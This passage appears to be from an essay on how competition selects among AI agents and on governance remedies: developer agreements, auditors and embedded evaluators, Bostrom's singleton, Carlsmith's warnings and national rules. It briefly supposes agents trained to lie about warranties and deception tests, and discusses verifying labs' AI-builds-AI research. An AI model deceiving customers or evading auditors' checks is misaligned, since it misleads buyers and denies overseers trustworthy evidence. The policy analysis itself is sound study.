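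The suspicion is reasonable for agreements about deliberation. Suppose developers agreed that every support agent would think for at least 8,000 tokens per complaint. An operator whose agent had been using 3,000 would pay the developers another $50,000 per million complaints. An agreement not to train agents to lie about warranties would bring in no such revenue. Regulators' guidance could let developers share deception tests and incident reports while forbidding them to fix prices or agree on a minimum amount of reasoning.

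A government can also impose the same duty on everyone, so that competitors do not need a private agreement. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary version. According to Anthropic, its signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Any such arrangement needs a way to detect cheating. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in verifying commitments about the pace of development, but agreements about deliberation would also require someone to check what operators do with their settings.

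### Controlling selection everywhere

Bostrom's long-term remedy is to change what competition rewards. Society could tax minds that only work and grow, and subsidise those that are conscious and enjoy play, art or friendship. He argues that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could sustain such a policy. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or even a shared moral code that includes its own enforcement.

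The earlier example of 990 agents with interests beyond work and 10 that care only about growth shows why the policy would have to cover the whole world. If a tax reduced the growth of all 10 from 3% a year to 1%, the 990 would keep their 99% share. If the tax applied to only five of the 10, the other five would keep growing at 3%, and after 500 years the 990 would hold about 1%, compared with 0.5% without any tax.

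Carlsmith also sees a need for some limits on competition, but he warns that enforcing them may harm people or minds that have done nothing wrong yet. He compares an authority that keeps new rivals from becoming powerful to Cronus, who in Greek myth ate his children so that none could grow strong enough to overthrow him.

He also warns against comparing real competition with idealized control. A world authority might turn out totalitarian or incompetent. It could behave like a guild or a monopoly, keeping newcomers out while its own work gets worse, and it could end experiment and discovery. Its members would still compete with one another, so it would need to control selection within itself without permanently freezing its values. Curiosity and reflection could fare especially badly, since the authority would have the most reason to silence people who question its aims.

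Weaker measures would be enough to protect these dispositions in today's agents. Bostrom's argument assumes rivals that no authority can reach, but a shop's customers can complain to a court in their own country, and a few developers supply a large share of agents. Cost pressure can also help a national rule spread. Suppose one large country requires honest sales agents, and a developer would spend $20 million a year to maintain a separate, less honest model for the rest of the world, which would bring in an extra $15 million. The developer would save $5 million a year by selling the honest model everywhere.

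National rules are weaker for agents that developers use in their own research. These agents have no customers to complain about them, and a country that required them to stop and question their instructions might fall behind one that didn't. NPR reports that METR's findings about Anthropic's research have already led some people in the field to call for regulation of AI that builds more powerful AI. Countries could agree to limit this competition without creating a world government, provided they could check one another's laboratories. Checking would be difficult because the evidence they would most need is probably much like what Anthropic removed from METR's report.
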